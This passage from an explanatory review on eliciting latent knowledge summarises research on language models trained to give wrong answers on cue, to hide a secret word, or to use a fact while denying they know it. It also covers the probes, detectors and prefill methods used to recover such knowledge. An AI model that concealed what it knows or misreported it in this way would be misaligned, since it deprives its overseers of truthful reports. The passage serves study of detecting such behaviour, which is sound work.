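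If such a matrix exists, the system doesn't need to compute it, because the weights ΨᵀR on the machine's features reproduce both the person's feedback and the true values. The system can look for weights that reproduce the feedback when applied to ε̂, then apply them to λ̂ to score what really happened. This gives the right values if λ̂ and ε̂ also meet the uniqueness condition, which may take a lot of feedback. For example, if the machine's descriptions of trajectories vary in 4,096 independent ways, the person has to judge at least 4,096 observations.

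In practice, λ̂ could be the activations of a very capable AI model that sees the whole trajectory. For ε̂, Lang and Forré suggest showing the same model only what the person saw, telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They report no experiments with these, and they call belief-compatibility the most speculative part of the proposal. Work on sparse autoencoders and probes makes a linear translation plausible, but the theory requires an exact one. The theory also assumes that the person's values are a weighted sum of features and that the person can report scores directly. Lang and Forré leave approximate and non-linear versions to future work.

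The function ε̂ is in effect a human simulator. The method deliberately uses it to interpret feedback, then replaces it with λ̂. This replacement works only if one matrix fits both functions. A model told to think like the evaluator might leave its own information about the diamond in place and represent the evaluator's belief somewhere else. Weights fitted to the feedback would then apply to the evaluator's belief, and the system might go back to rewarding convincing footage. Researchers could test for this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they know exactly.

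### Language models that give wrong answers on cue

Experiments on eliciting knowledge have mostly used language models trained to misreport or conceal something. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so it should label "32 + 45 = 87" true.

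The researchers then trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. In the main test, they trained each probe on Alice's prompts for the easiest quarter of the questions and applied it to Bob's prompts for the hardest quarter. In the training examples, the truth and the model's answer were nearly always the same, so the probe could have learned to track either. This is much like the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

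Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best of the transferred probes scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

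Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to give. The researchers also built a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the probes' readings. Without training on any of Bob's examples, it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. A detector like this could warn people not to trust an answer, even if it can't supply the right one.

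Mallen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. It needs almost no labels, so people could in principle train it on hard questions they can't answer. It recovered 54% of the gap after training on easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions. Its main advantage was that it rarely switched to tracking the model's answers.

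These results give some support to the hope that training on easy questions produces a translator. However, the researchers had taught the models to answer correctly in Alice's prompts, and each of Bob's mistakes follows a rule that a person can state in one sentence. The two concepts a probe could learn were both human ones, and neither was hard to express.

### Secrets that a model can put into words

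Later experiments hid the knowledge more thoroughly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to work it out from examples of hints. Both methods that used only the model's text and methods that read its activations recovered the word.

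In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. With all three families, the most effective methods for eliciting the fact involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. These methods didn't require looking inside the model, because it could already express the secret in ordinary words once its reply had been started.

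*MechELK* (2026) tests whether a network uses a concept as well as whether the concept can be found in it. The method locates promising activations with sparse autoencoders, intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations, and then steers the model towards stating its latent knowledge. It identified such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers have to know the right answer to count the model's answer as wrong, so this figure is little evidence of how well the method works on facts that only the machine can detect.

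*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model to report information the model holds. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which a separate system reading them from outside would have to learn to interpret. But if people train the persona on answers they can check, it could still learn to report what they would believe, like the reporter in the vault example.

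These experiments show that a model can represent something and fail to output it, which is only part of the vault problem. None of them tests a real difference between human concepts and a model's, because the hidden facts are sums, words and a user's gender, and the models learned from human text.

Chess would allow a better test, because AlphaZero developed its concepts without human games. Researchers could train a reporter on AlphaZero's activations, using positions in which a club player can tell whether White can win a piece by force. They could then test it on positions that club players usually get wrong but a long computer search can resolve. If the reporter repeated the club players' mistakes, it would be a human simulator.
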